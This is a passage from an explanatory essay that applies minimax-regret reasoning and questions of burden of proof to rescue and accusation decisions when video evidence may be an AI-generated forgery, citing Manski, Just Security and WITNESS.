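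Small reversible steps limit the loss from bait. Sending two people ahead with a boat lost 3 points if the village was dry and 8 if it was flooded. Its worst regret is therefore 8, compared with 10 for sending everyone, so the small team is the minimax-regret choice. An agency with several boats can also spread the risk by sending only some of them. Manski shows that a planner using minimax regret will often split people between two treatments to limit the size of either error. If the agency has three boats and each accounts for a third of the losses, sending two has a worst regret of 6.7. In a real rescue, the first boat probably does more good than the third, so the best split may be different.

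These steps help less against an ambush, because two people can be killed as easily as ten. The researchers can't make only part of an accusation, but they can appeal for access. If a mistaken appeal loses 5 points and a correct one loses nothing, the worst regret from appealing is 5, just below the 6 for waiting.

Keeping exact triggers private makes bait harder to design. An agency could publish the kinds of evidence it considers and share the numbers only with its managers and auditors, so they can check that staff followed the rule. A forger can still learn roughly where the threshold is by sending several videos and watching which boats leave. Secrecy also makes it harder for people in the valley to know what to send, so the agency should tell them which details help, such as a landmark and a callback number, even though forgers will read the same advice.

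In a later report, CheckFirst advises journalists and fact-checkers to describe the whole campaign when they report a fake from it, so that they do not amplify one false story at a time. No one appears to have measured how well these defences work in aid operations.

### Who should have to prove it?

Arithmetic cannot settle who should have to prove that footage is real. An organisation that begins by disbelieving footage makes the people in it prove their own suffering. Alimardani and Rigot describe this burden falling on the victims in Minab. They borrow the phrase "ambient uncertainty" from shirin anlen of WITNESS to describe the general doubt that AI creates in war, which lets every side dismiss evidence against it. If documenters must prove every clip while the accused can simply call it fake, the people with the least power may often be the least believed, which Just Security calls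 "epistemic injustice".

Those who want proof first also have moral reasons. It would be wrong to condemn someone for murder on the basis of a forgery, and a donor who pays a scammer has less to give to a family that is really hungry. The people who doubted Saeed Ismail, the young man in Gaza whose blanket had misspelled words on it, suspected such a scam, and Novak found it easy to see why many people are sceptical. Just Security accepts that relying on a deepfake could badly damage an investigation, but warns that too much caution could exclude important evidence.

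Part of the dispute comes from confusing how much proof is needed with who has to gather it. An organisation can keep a high standard and still do most of the work itself. GoFundMe could check Ismail's campaign privately, whereas strangers online expected him to convince them one by one. A rights group can likewise have one careful conversation with the person who filmed a clip, then trace the clip, find other witnesses and ask the army for its evidence without troubling that person again.

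Just Security favours a middle course for courts, in which judges specify what information should accompany a recording, such as its metadata, how someone found it and who has handled it. It also recommends investment in tools such as eyeWitness, an app that embeds metadata and a cryptographic hash as someone films. This would help trained documenters, but a villager filming a flood on a phone will not have the app. If agencies came to expect the app, they would put the burden back on the people least able to carry it.

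In the boat case, the coordinator has little reason to ask the village for proof, because she is offering help and nobody is accused. The researchers bear the burden of proof for the accusation because they are the ones making it.

### Can lives and credibility share a scale?

Minimax regret does not require a probability, but the coordinator still has to compare a wasted trip with a delayed rescue, and the researchers have to compare a false accusation with silence. Some philosophers doubt that such outcomes can always be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods, which no common measure can rank, among four major challenges to the theory that people should maximise expected utility.

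Manski argues for measuring the harms on each side, because recognising a trade-off does not settle it. A doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively, for example, has to know how bad the illness and the side effects are. A rights group could treat a loss of credibility as harm to people too, since its credibility is valuable largely because it protects people in later crises. The group would then be comparing harm to people on both sides. But a false accusation also harms the soldiers accused, and it would be wrong even if nobody ever found out. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a rational person with unresolved conflicts between values may face a choice with no best option.

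The organisation can test how much the disagreement matters by using ranges for the losses too. Suppose colleagues put the loss from a false accusation between 60 and 400 points. The probability needed to accuse now instead of waiting six hours then lies between 0.91 and 0.985, so at a probability of 0.5 all of them should wait. If they put the loss from a wasted trip between 5 and 50, the coordinator's threshold for sending the boat lies between 0.22 and 0.74, so at 0.5 they would disagree about sending it. Only the relief decision depends on values here, and her managers should discuss those values before the rain starts.

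When colleagues disagree, it is better to ask each of them which action they would take than to average their numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no single compromise can be relied on to respect every preference they all share. Colleagues might all prefer to send two people ahead, for example, while their averaged figures favour something else.
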